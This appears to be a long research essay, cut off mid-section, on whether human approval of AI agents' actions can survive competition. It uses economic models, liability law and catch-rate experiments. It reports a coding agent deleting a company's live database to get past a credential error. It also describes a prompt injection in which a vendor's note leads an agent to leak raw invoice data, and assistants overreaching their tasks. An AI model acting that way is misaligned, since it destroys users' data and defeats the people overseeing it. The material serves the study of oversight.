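# Whether a human-approval requirement can last once autonomous AI is in wide use

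## What a human-approval requirement is and what it would mean to keep it

A human-approval requirement is a rule that an AI system may not take a given action until a person, called the approver, consents. The rule can be part of a law, a contract or the software itself. It matters most for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a command line, a browser or a payment account. An agent's bad command takes effect when it runs, while a chatbot's bad answer does nothing until somebody acts on it. An approval step requires the agent to wait for a person's consent before the command runs. An unsupervised system, meaning one that acts without waiting for any person's consent, avoids this delay.

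An accident in April 2026 shows the kind of action at issue. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports the account of Jeremy Crane, who runs PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing) when it ran into a mismatched credential. To get past the problem, it deleted a storage volume, which wiped the live database in about nine seconds. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives the view from Railway, the company hosting the data. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine that gave it access to everything in the account, and Railway's programming interface carried out deletions immediately. Someone who deleted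 the same volume by hand in Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway later recovered the data.

If deletions had required approval, the agent would have written the same command, but the software would have held it, shown it to an approver, and run it only if the approver agreed. Crane later asked for such a requirement and added that the agent must not be able to complete the confirmation itself, so the request should reach a person by text message or email, for example. Railway instead now holds deletions made through the programming interface for 48 hours, during which the owner can undo them. An undo window protects against this kind of accident about as well as an approver would, and nobody has to wait for approval. Approval is therefore worth the delay mainly for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment or publishing a secret.

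### Forms of supervision, in order of cost

Per-action approval, where the system asks for consent before each step, takes the most time. The total is the number of requests times the time each one takes, including the wait before the approver notices it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way in the Manual setting described in Anthropic's *permission modes*, stopping before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. As a result, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a user cannot start a large task and walk away.

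Under plan approval, a person consents once to a plan or a set of limits, and the system then acts alone within it. Claude Code also has a mode for this, in which the agent reads files and writes a proposal but normally edits nothing until the user accepts. Plan approval requires far fewer approvals, but the person sees much less detail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level argument. The PocketOS deletion fits that description, because a plan to "fix the credential problem in staging" would have looked fine to almost any approver.

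With monitoring, the system works without waiting for approval while a person watches and can stop it. This may still take more of that person's time than approving a plan does, and it works only if the person can react before the harm is done, which is probably not possible when the harm takes nine seconds.

The least demanding form is review after the fact, in which a person inspects finished work and corrects it. Programmers do this when they let Claude Code edit files freely and read through the changes later, which is sensible for files with a saved history. But this review comes too late for anything irreversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that if an agent commits an irreversible action before asking, the person is only being notified and has no control.

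Most deployments mix these. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes escalation triggers, which let an agent run alone until it meets a risk signal (sensitive data, an irreversible operation, low confidence) and then make it stop and ask a human. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of agent loops, the routines that agents repeat as they work, and found human approval in 36 percent of them, mostly where actions were destructive, financial, external or on live systems.

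An automated check is software, often another AI model, that allows or blocks an action in place of a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a second model reviews each proposed action, and the program goes back to asking the user only after repeated blocks. Automated checks are the most serious alternative to human approval, because a firm that adopts one can stop waiting for a person and still say that something checks every action.

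Other writers classify the same arrangements by the person's role. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) names five levels after the user's role. At the fourth, the user is an approver whom the agent consults on consequential actions, and at the fifth, an observer with activity logs and an emergency off switch. Such scales are older than AI agents, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work.

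### What "kept" can mean

A human-approval requirement could be said to last if the rule stays on the books, if a person still actually consents before the action, as the rule requires, or if approvers still stop bad actions. One of these can continue without the others more easily than one might expect.

A rule can remain in place while nobody follows it. Crane noted that Cursor's published advice stresses human approval for privileged operations, yet no approval step stood between the agent and the database. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) reports that OpenAI relies on the human judgement of hundreds of contractors, who read users' prompts and grade its models' answers, and that several of them lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

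People can also comply to the letter while approvers stop very little. Approval is nominal when a person merely consents, and effective when the person would stop a bad action. The measure of the difference is the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that a check stops. Two habits pull it down:

- Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as approvers face many requests that are nearly all harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as the result of a lot of clicking "approve".
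- Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts and that paid testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, since most requests are harmless and should be approved. The testers' catch rate is stronger evidence, though it comes from a company promoting a substitute for human approval. Military targeting is a worse case than coding. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of officers approving the output of AI targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, without understanding how the system had classified the target.

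The practice can also exist without a rule, or survive a rule's repeal. Nothing in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* suggests that a law required approval in those 36 percent of loops. Their designers seem to have wanted a person to approve the dangerous steps.

An approval requirement can cover fewer actions and still prevent more harm, provided the software is good at picking out the actions that need a person. The share of harmful actions stopped is the share that reach an approver multiplied by the share of those that the approver refuses. If every action needs consent and approvers refuse 13.6 percent of the harmful ones, the requirement stops 13.6 percent of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a looser rule sends only half the harmful actions to an approver, who sees far fewer requests and refuses 40 percent of the harmful ones. That rule stops 20 percent. Picking out the right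 actions is hard when the software misjudges what an action will affect, as the PocketOS agent did when it assumed the deletion was confined to a test environment.

### Why it might not last, and why it might

The argument that the requirement will not last starts with delay. People review at human speed, so as agents become faster and more capable, waiting for approval takes up a larger share of the total time. A firm that drops the step finishes sooner. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers who adopted auto mode, users of the mode ship about 25 percent more code changes, though keener users may have switched first, so the absence of approval prompts may not explain the whole difference. Customers notice speed and price but rarely see the approval step, and investors reward growth, so a firm whose managers would prefer to keep approval loses ground to one whose managers do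 not care.

Part of the damage is also an externality, a loss to people who did not choose to run the risk. The car rental businesses that depended on PocketOS, for example, had not chosen its coding agent. A firm that bears only some of the harm will spend too little on preventing it.

Gwern Branwen goes further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that an AI that acts and learns from acting becomes both more intelligent and more useful than one that only advises. Branwen concludes that a world restricted to advisory AIs would be a highly unstable equilibrium. An AI that must ask before acting is somewhere between the two, and the same pressure toward autonomy applies to it more weakly.

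A second, less obvious threat to the requirement doesn't depend on competitors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing an automated system erodes the skill and attention the job requires, so human approval becomes less effective even where everyone means to keep it. They also note that an agent's user both wants the task done and has to police how the agent does it.

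One argument that a human-approval requirement can last is that many industries have kept expensive human checks for decades. Airlines still pay for two pilots, and patients still need a prescriber's signature for many drugs. When an enforced rule binds every competitor, they all bear the cost and none can gain an advantage by skipping the check. Requiring approval only for irreversible steps can also greatly reduce the cost. Firms also have their own reasons to want human approval, since an autonomous system can erase their records in seconds.

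*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) gives some support to each side. Most practitioners in the paper expected monitoring to replace human approval, now the norm in their work, as confidence grew. The exception was a defence case, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions and so rules out that change however good the technology gets.

Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of approval requirement in mind. The argument from competition is strong against requiring approval for each action when any user can switch the requirement off, while a narrow check that binds everyone has strong support from the argument from precedent. The two arguments conflict over actions where speed wins business and the rule doesn't cover some competitors.

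A requirement might also end for a good reason, if a system's record shows that the approver no longer adds anything. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that better-aligned AI will make oversight obsolete, because that would depend on advances that nobody has yet demonstrated. But if it did, dropping the approver would be no loss, and it would be wrong to attribute the change to competitive pressure.

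### Means of keeping it, and what the evidence can show

A legal mandate can bind every competitor in a jurisdiction, which no single firm's policy can, but it can also arrive late or fit the technology badly. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents break the assumption that a human user stands between an AI system and its effects. It also reports that the European Union's AI Act will now apply its duties on high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14, only from December 2027 and August 2028. McClune complains that nobody says exactly how to provide or enforce that oversight.

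Technical enforcement means building the requirement into software, credentials or hardware so that the action fails without consent. For example, when a program runs a recent version of Claude Code with default settings and no user present, an action that needs approval fails unless someone has allowed it beforehand. Technical enforcement is the most direct way to secure compliance, but it cannot make an approver read the request, and it protects only the paths it covers. Railway had safeguards in its dashboard, but the agent went through the programming interface.

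Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, and customer demand remain. Crane's complaint drew more than 6.8 million views, and Railway changed its interface within days. But Crane also told ABC News that he would keep using AI every day and that it would be "stupid not to". Customers who want protection after an accident may still refuse to wait for human approval.

No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Economic models can show how expensive a check must be before the firms that keep it lose out, but not what checks actually cost. Experiments directly measure how often approvers catch dangers, but the dangers are usually planted and the approvers have nothing of their own at stake. Usage records from deployed agents show what people do when approval is optional, but most come from companies that sell the agents, and they provide little evidence about behaviour under a mandate. Legal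 history can establish that a rule survived, and sometimes that firms obeyed it, but seldom that the required signature prevented any harm. A working design for technical enforcement proves that enforcement is possible, but not that anyone will adopt it.

Only the older industries have decades of experience with costly human checks under commercial pressure, but they are an imperfect guide to AI agents because agents act much faster. A second pilot or a prescribing doctor works at roughly the pace of the activity, whereas an agent can issue its next command before an approver has finished reading the last one. Trading and weapons come closer to that speed, and in those fields the slower side may lose outright.

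## Economic models of whether supervised systems can compete

How much a firm loses by keeping a human-approval requirement depends on a handful of quantities. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it goes ahead, and s the share of that loss that falls on the firm. Without approval, each action costs the firm p × s × L in expected harm. With approval at a catch rate of q, expected harm falls to p × (1 − q) × s × L, but the firm also pays r for the approver's time and d for the delay. Subtracting one total from the other, approval pays for the firm when

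p × q × s × L > r + d

The test for society leaves out s, because a loss counts the same whoever bears it.

### A worked example

This example assumes that one action in 10,000 is harmful and that a harmful action costs €100,000. The approver costs €60 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each request, which comes to €0.50, and the delay costs another €0.20. The catch rate is 13.6 percent, which Anthropic measured among paid testers. The other numbers are invented, only to show how the quantities combine.

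Expected harm is then €10 per action. Approval removes 13.6 percent of it, or €1.36, and costs €0.70, so society gains €0.66. But a firm that bears 30 percent of the loss receives only €0.41 of the €1.36. It loses €0.29 on every approval, so it stops requiring approval.

With these numbers, society should want approval for any action that could cost more than about €51,000, while the firm wants it only above about €172,000. Between those figures, the firm skips approvals that society should want, but above the higher figure it keeps them even without a law. This fits what the large agent platforms do. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock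 Agents can hand control back to a person, who can change the details of an action before it runs.

The condition ignores the cost of harmless actions that approvers wrongly refuse. It also treats q as fixed, although approval fatigue lowers it and, according to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), time pressure does too. A firm that requires approval for every action therefore pays for more approvals, each of which is less useful.

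More reliable agents also weaken the case for approval. If the agent in the example became twice as reliable, an approval would prevent only €0.68 of harm and would no longer be worth €0.70, even to society. But people tend to give reliable agents bigger jobs, which raises L, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

An automated check could screen commands before they reach the approver. Anthropic's caught 89 percent of dangerous commands, so 11 percent would get through. If the errors are independent, meaning that the approver is as likely to catch a dangerous command the software missed as any other, approval is worth €0.15 to society. It would then be worth its cost only for losses above about €468,000.

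Independence is a strong assumption, and the €0.15 estimate depends on it. If the two checks tend to miss the same things, the approver adds less than €0.15, and adds nothing if the software already stops everything a person would have stopped. If they tend to miss different things, the approver could in principle catch all of the remaining 11 percent. Knowing each check's catch rate isn't enough to determine how much their misses overlap.

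| Situation | Worth of one approval to society | Worth to a firm bearing 30 percent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver alone | €1.36 | €0.41 | €0.70 |
| After an automated check, independent errors | €0.15 | €0.04 | €0.70 |
| After an automated check, approver catches nothing it missed | €0 | €0 | €0.70 |
| After an automated check, approver catches everything it missed | €1.10 | €0.33 | €0.70 |

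Human approval after the automated check would be worth its cost to society only if the approver caught about 64 percent of the commands that the software let through. That would be difficult for someone who catches 13.6 percent overall, but an expert who sees only the doubtful cases might manage it.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) also finds, in a market simulation, that a small amount of human checking removes little harm. Platforms and sellers in the simulation learn to exploit AI shopping agents, which favour products according to their position in a list. Harm fell by 9 percent when consumers overrode the agent on 10 percent of purchases, by 20 percent when they overrode it on 20 percent, and by 59 percent when they overrode it on 50 percent. The simulation favours human oversight by assuming that every consumer who overrides the agent picks the best product.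 The paper recommends correcting the agents' bias instead, which in the terms used here means lowering p rather than raising q.

### What happens as agents get faster

If an agent takes 6 seconds per action, it can finish a job of 100 actions in 10 minutes without supervision. If a person must approve every action and takes 30 seconds each time, the approvals add 50 minutes and the job takes 60. If the agent becomes twice as fast, the job takes 5 minutes without approvals and 55 with them. The supervised system goes from taking six times as long as the unsupervised one to taking eleven times as long, although the approver works as fast as before.

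A firm that requires approval also gains little from buying the faster agent. It saves 8 percent of its time, while a rival that runs the agent unsupervised saves half. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that oversight can undermine the core value of agents, their ability to operate autonomously.

The ratio exaggerates the problem for many kinds of work, though. The supervised job takes 50 minutes longer in both cases, and a customer who wants the result by tomorrow morning won't care. The ratio matters when being first wins the business. Otherwise d depends on how much the extra minutes are worth, which doesn't increase when a rival's agent gets faster.

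A firm can offset much of the delay by running other agents while one waits, but the approver's pay is harder to avoid. A person who takes 30 seconds per request can clear only 120 requests an hour, or 1.2 of these jobs, and the approvals for one job cost €50 in pay. If the agent's own running costs fall from €10 to €1 per job, approvals go from 83 to 98 percent of the total cost and become the obvious thing to cut.

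Requiring approval for fewer actions changes these numbers the most. If only five of the 100 actions need approval, approvals add two and a half minutes to each job, and one approver can handle 24 jobs an hour. The supervised system then takes 12.5 minutes per job, compared with 10 for the unsupervised one. If the agent works twice as fast, the times are 7.5 and 5 minutes. The supervised system's relative delay still grows as the agent gets faster, but few customers would switch supplier over two and a half minutes.

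### A model of an economy short of checkers

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend the comparison from one firm to a whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) They argue that people's capacity to check what AI agents do will limit the agents' value more than any shortage of intelligence will.

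The model ranks tasks from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). Automating task i costs i / K, where K combines computing power and accumulated knowledge. Firms automate a task when this cost is below the human wage. Doubling K therefore doubles the share of tasks that agents do, until they do all of them.

The cost to verify a task has a different formula, w × t / S, where w is the checker's wage, t is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was good, and S is the checker's stock of experience. A compiler reports a programming error within milliseconds, while it may take years to learn whether a venture capital investment was good. Catalini and colleagues count that wait as a cost because whoever vouches for the work remains responsible until the outcome is known. An experienced checker can judge the work earlier, so a higher S lowers the cost. A firm verifies when the cost is below a budget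 B, the most that checking is worth to it. In the notation of the worked example, B corresponds to p × q × s × L, and the cost to verify corresponds to r + d.

The gap is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. If agents can do half of all tasks and people can afford to check 40 percent, the gap is 10 percentage points. If K then doubles, agents can do every task but people can still afford to check only 40 percent, so the gap grows to 60 points. Catalini and colleagues point out that this simple difference can mislead, because some tasks are easy to check but hard to automate. The dangerous tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and they call this group the "Runaway Risk Zone".

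A firm with such a task can pay a person to do it, pay more for checking than the checking is worth to the firm, or let the agent work unchecked. Suppose automation saves €20 per task and the expected harm from unchecked work is €50, of which the firm bears 30 percent, or €15. The firm gains €5 by deploying the agent unchecked, while society as a whole loses €30. The paper therefore calls unverified deployment "privately rational". It calls the harm that others bear a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the work passes every test the firm can measure but fails in some way that nobody measured.

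Each firm also has a reason to free ride by letting another firm be the first to work out how to check agents well, because competitors can use the tools and precedents that the first firm produces.

Catalini and colleagues describe two processes that would keep widening the gap at the expense of human oversight. One, which they call the Missing Junior Loop, is that people become good checkers by doing routine work first, and agents are taking over that work. In the simplified model, long-run experience is proportional to the total time people spend on routine work and simulated practice. If routine work supplies 80 percent of that time and automation halves the routine work, experience eventually falls by 40 percent and, at an unchanged wage, the cost of verifying every task rises by two thirds. The paper cites a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations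 exposed to AI, which is evidence that there are fewer juniors but not yet that checkers are getting worse.

The other process, the Codifier's Curse, comes from the checking itself. Each correction or code review that an expert writes is a training example that makes the expert's own task cheaper to automate. The experts firms need to supervise agents today therefore help build the agents that replace them.

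These two processes are why the paper calls the human-in-the-loop equilibrium "dynamically unstable", though the phrase is a bit stronger than the mathematics supports. In the model, experience settles at a stable level for any fixed amount of work and practice. It declines because computing power is assumed to grow steadily. A society that kept raising the time spent on simulated practice could hold experience where it was, and Catalini and colleagues derive how much practice that would take. So human oversight in this model can be sustained, but it needs constant upkeep.

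### Can checking get much cheaper?

Most of the pessimism depends on the assumption that human checking will stay expensive while everything around it becomes cheap. The model includes no data to support this assumption, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

The formula makes verification expensive mainly where outcomes take years to appear, as in corporate strategy. The actions for which people most want an approval step are often ones whose effects can be checked beforehand. For example, good software can tell the approver in one sentence whether a command will delete the live database. Such previews can still improve a great deal.

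The paper itself describes results, such as mathematical proofs and protein structures, that take far less work to check than to produce, and that a person can confirm without understanding how the AI found them. It also predicts that better monitoring tools and tamper-evident records of what an agent did will help. Each of these reduces the time or skill needed for a check.

The main model holds the wage fixed, so a loss of experience makes checking more expensive. In an extension, experts' pay rises faster than their experience. Taken literally, this implies that losing experience would make checking cheaper, the reverse of the Missing Junior Loop. Making pay depend on how scarce experts are across the economy could reconcile the two, but Catalini and colleagues leave the full treatment of their extensions to a later version.

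The largest doubt is about using AI to check AI. The paper accepts that this would push the measured cost of verification toward zero as computing gets cheaper, but argues that an agent and a checker built on similar models share blind spots, so the checker approves the errors that matter. It models this as a penalty, which it assumes is large but doesn't estimate.

Some evidence suggests that language models share blind spots. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a legal and economic model of AI liability, cites a test of more than 350 language models. On one of its tasks, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. But an automated check with blind spots can still be better than a distracted person, as the 89 percent against 13.6 percent suggests. Firms can also reduce the overlap by choosing a checker from a different family of models.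 Bauer describes a method that sorted 58 models into families with 94 percent accuracy, which an outside auditor could use to test a firm's claim that its checker comes from a different family.

The assumption is therefore more plausible for human checking than for checking in general, which makes a human-approval requirement harder to sustain. If automated checks become cheap while human checks stay expensive, the firm in the model can verify its agents automatically and has even less reason to pay an approver.

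### The wider argument about competition

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion without a formal model and apply it to far more than firms. They argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people's work. As AI replaces that work, the dependence disappears, and human influence declines even if no AI system seizes power. Competition drives this process, because companies that keep strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage to those that give AI systems substantial control, and might become uncompetitive.

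The break-even condition leaves out some pressures. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but face few equivalent costs for AI, so the law favors AI. Firms also stop training people for jobs they expect to automate, which starts the Missing Junior Loop before the automation arrives.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe the same erosion of human control in terms of national security. Those who refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind competitors who do. Competitors then need more AI just to keep up, people lose the skills to take back control, and switching the systems off becomes too disruptive to consider. On this account, people lose authority through small, sensible decisions that each save some time or money, without ever deciding to give it up.

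The mechanism is plausible, but the whole argument depends on the size of the disadvantage, which neither work estimates. On a job with 100 approvals, the firm that loses €0.29 on each is €29 worse off than a rival that skips them. That loss would put the firm out of business if the job sells for €50, but at €5,000 it is 0.6 percent of the price, and plenty of firms survive with larger disadvantages. With five approvals per job, the loss is €1.45.

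How much a slower competitor loses also depends on what it refuses to do. Hendrycks and colleagues describe people who won't rely on AI for decisions, but a firm that lets an agent do all the work and requires human approval for five steps has already adopted AI, and gives up only a small part of the benefit.

### When every competitor bears the cost

The usual reply is that a cost every competitor bears gives none of them an edge. Suppose the law requires those 100 approvals of every firm, so none loses business to a rival for keeping the approver. Each firm's costs rise by €29 per job, and in a competitive market the price rises by about as much. If the 70 percent of losses that firms don't bear falls on their customers, the customers pay about €29 more per job but avoid about €95 of expected harm.

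A firm can't sell that bargain on its own because customers can't see the approvals. Catalini and colleagues expect a "lemons market", in which buyers won't pay extra for checked work because they can't tell it from unchecked work, and careful suppliers lose out.

A mandate equalises costs only among the firms it binds. A firm still gains €0.29 each time it secretly skips an approval, so if inspectors detect one skipped approval in 1,000, the fine for each one detected must exceed about €290 to remove the incentive. Foreign rivals may face no such rule. Catalini and colleagues model competition between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country cares about its lead over the other and so cuts safety measures that slow it down. Some competitors may also be impossible to identify. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, describes AI services that keep running and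 collecting payments after the record of who owns them is lost. Such a service could undercut traceable rivals by avoiding tax, and it would presumably ignore an approval rule too. Fagan proposes bounties for whoever takes control of such a service, so that it would have an owner who could be held legally responsible.

Companies may also try to change the rule. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of the money on influencing policy and public opinion. A firm that willingly complies today may lobby for repeal once its agents are faster and the approver's pay makes up most of its costs.

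But the most awkward problem is that a rule can make every firm ask for consent without making approvers check equally carefully. Suppose a firm tells its approvers to take 5 seconds instead of 30. It saves about €0.42 in pay on each request and avoids some of the delay. Even if the approvers then catch nothing, the firm loses only €0.41 per request from harm they used to prevent. Firms then compete by spending less on approval instead of skipping it, and the requirement survives in name only. European payment rules demand an approval step from all competing providers, so they offer a real test of how far an equal burden protects such a step.

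### Liability and insurance

Making firms pay for more of the harm they cause raises s, the share of losses they bear. This gives them more reason to seek human approval and to employ approvers who read what they approve. In the worked example, the firm bears 30 percent of losses, but it would keep approval voluntarily if it bore more than about 51.5 percent.

Catalini and colleagues put much of their hope in strict liability and compulsory insurance, which raise the budget B. They predict that firms would then compete on their ability to take responsibility for an agent's work, selling guaranteed outcomes instead of software. They expect scarce human experts to end up at the few firms large enough to bear the risk.

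However, liability pushes firms toward whichever check prevents the most harm for the money, whether or not that is human approval. With the 89 percent check in place and independent errors, even a firm that bore the whole loss would drop the approver for anything under €468,000. Fagan expects legal duties to change in the same way. Once a tool is better than the people who would check it, company directors could probably meet their duty of oversight without human verification, just as nobody expects an accountant to redo a calculator's sums by hand.

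The law can also raise s only as far as the firm's ability to pay. A firm with €1 million in assets can bear at most a tenth of a €10 million loss, whatever a court orders. Insurance pays victims the rest, but it removes the firm's own reason to take care unless the insurer charges less to firms with good checks or refuses to cover the others.

The claimant then has to prove that the AI system was at fault. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive makes proof easier by requiring disclosure of evidence and by letting courts presume in the claimant's favour when the technology is too complex to analyse. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026.

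A supplier can also promise by contract to pay if its work fails, and Bauer asks how large a payment courts will enforce. The size matters because clients can't always prove a failure. In a software project where a client could normally prove 85 percent of errors, that share can fall to 51 percent under Bauer's formula if the checking model shares enough blind spots with the model that did the work. A supplier that promises only to cover the actual loss then expects to pay 51 percent of it, just below the 51.5 percent at which approval becomes worthwhile in the worked example (the closeness of the two figures is a coincidence). To fully compensate the client on average, the promised payment has to be almost twice the loss.

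Many courts treat such a promise as a penalty and won't enforce it in full. Bauer reads American law as allowing only compensation. English courts ask whether the sum is out of proportion to a legitimate interest. For England, the model uses a ceiling of four times the loss, taken from a case about a default interest rate four times the standard one. India adopted the English test in December 2025. Austrian judges can reduce penalties, and the multiples they allow range from about 1.2 to 2. For negotiated contracts between German businesses, the reported range is 3 to 25.

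The original part of Bauer's argument is that these ceilings may depend on the market. The legitimate interest would be that the supplier keeps people who can take over from the AI. In the model, a court recognises that interest only if such promises actually distinguish suppliers who keep these people from those who don't. The promises do this only if everyone expects courts to enforce large ones. For England, expectations above 1.77 times the loss drift up to 4 times the loss, and expectations below 1.77 fall back to plain compensation.

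Insurers' exclusions for generative AI, which took effect in January 2026, could start that decline by leaving suppliers without the capital to back large promises. In the model, if the capital shortage is deep and lasts long enough, restoring the insurance won't restore the law. Bauer runs the model on 24 combinations of service and country and finds that no promise can work in 12 of them before the exclusions and in 20 after.

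Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, calibrated these figures rather than estimating them from data. Bauer knows of no court that has ruled on the interest at the centre of the model, and a single judgment could overturn the model. Software has checked the proofs of the core theorems, but it can't check their assumptions about how judges behave. Suppliers might also avoid the problem by writing the promise as a price adjustment, which English courts don't review as a penalty.

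Contracts of this kind protect only the client who signs them. In the PocketOS accident, a car rental business could have negotiated a promise from PocketOS. A customer whose booking was in the deleted database had no contract with PocketOS to negotiate, and protection against losses like theirs depends on what legislators and courts impose.

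## Experiments on whether approvers catch dangerous actions

Requiring approval is worthwhile only if approvers stop enough harm, so a requirement with a low catch rate is hard to defend against a manager cutting costs or a company lobbying for repeal. Researchers have measured catch rates by planting dangerous requests or faulty work and counting how many the reviewers stop. The results range from about 5 percent to 76 percent, so catch rates depend heavily on the conditions of review.

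### One dangerous command in a long session

The largest experiment produced the 13.6 percent figure. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

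The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 14 percent, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937, or 89 percent. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue doesn't explain all the misses, because the testers were already missing about five in six dangerous commands before they had much chance to tire.

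Anthropic also reports that the software blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that the software allowed. The software therefore missed 116 commands, of which testers caught six, about 5 percent. If the two checks' errors had been independent, testers would have caught about 16. In the worked example, the lower catch rate reduces the value to society of a human approval after the automated check from €0.15 to about €0.06, against a cost of €0.70. The estimate is rough because it rests on only six cases, and nobody in the experiment reviewed only the commands that the software rated doubtful.

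Some features of the design probably pushed the human figure down. The testers had no stake in the project, whereas a developer who could lose a week's work has more reason to read the prompt. The experiment covered only requests to run a single command, so it gives no catch rate for payments or whole plans. The comparison also counts only missed dangers, so a check that refused everything would score 100 percent. Anthropic also sells the product. These points could easily explain the difference between 13.6 percent and, say, 40 percent, but they are much less likely to explain a gap of 75 points. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

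### Approvers who expect trouble

Independent experiments with AI agents have found higher catch rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the actions that overreached. One of the seven, a call to the airport to confirm the flight, was arguably just helpful, and 30 of 34 people allowed it. Excluding that call raises the rate to about 68 percent.

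Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied dangers that are harder to detect because the requested step looks harmless and only the earlier steps reveal the problem. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is on the approved list and the file name looks ordinary. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt that briefly described the action, they stopped 45 percent of the unsafe requests.

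In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people review finished work. Thirty-six people who could program in Python each used a coding agent on six tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the visible checks but broke a requirement. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39 percent), even though the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

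| Who reviewed | What they reviewed | Share that was bad | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,053 paid testers | Permission prompts for commands | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| 36 programmers | Finished code that passed its checks | Two tasks in six (two more failed visibly) | 39% |
| 20 volunteers | Requests with a short description | Half | 45% |
| 34 lay users | Everyday actions by an assistant | Seven in 18 | 59.6% |

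The participants and tasks differ too much for a clean comparison, but the share of bad requests probably explains a good part of the spread in catch rates. People who see a questionable request every minute or two come to expect them, and wary people also refuse harmless requests. Hossain's volunteers refused 8 percent of the harmless ones with the conventional prompt. In ordinary work, if one action in 10,000 is harmful, an approver that wary would block about 800 harmless actions for every harmful one. No firm would put up with this for long, so approvers in daily use learn to say yes, and they catch fewer harmful actions as they refuse less. On this point Anthropic's experiment is the most realistic of the four, even though its testers had nothing to lose.

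Reviewers are also poor judges of how well they have checked. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants who missed a silent defect still rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases with a rating. A rule that tells approvers to ask for help when unsure would have missed most of these cases. Time spent was a better guide, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

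*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 69 percent of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code, and 51 percent found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Only 20 percent said they logged or audited what their agents did.

### Experts and wrong advice

One might hope that trained professionals do better than hired testers. Medicine has the most evidence on this, and at first sight it conflicts.

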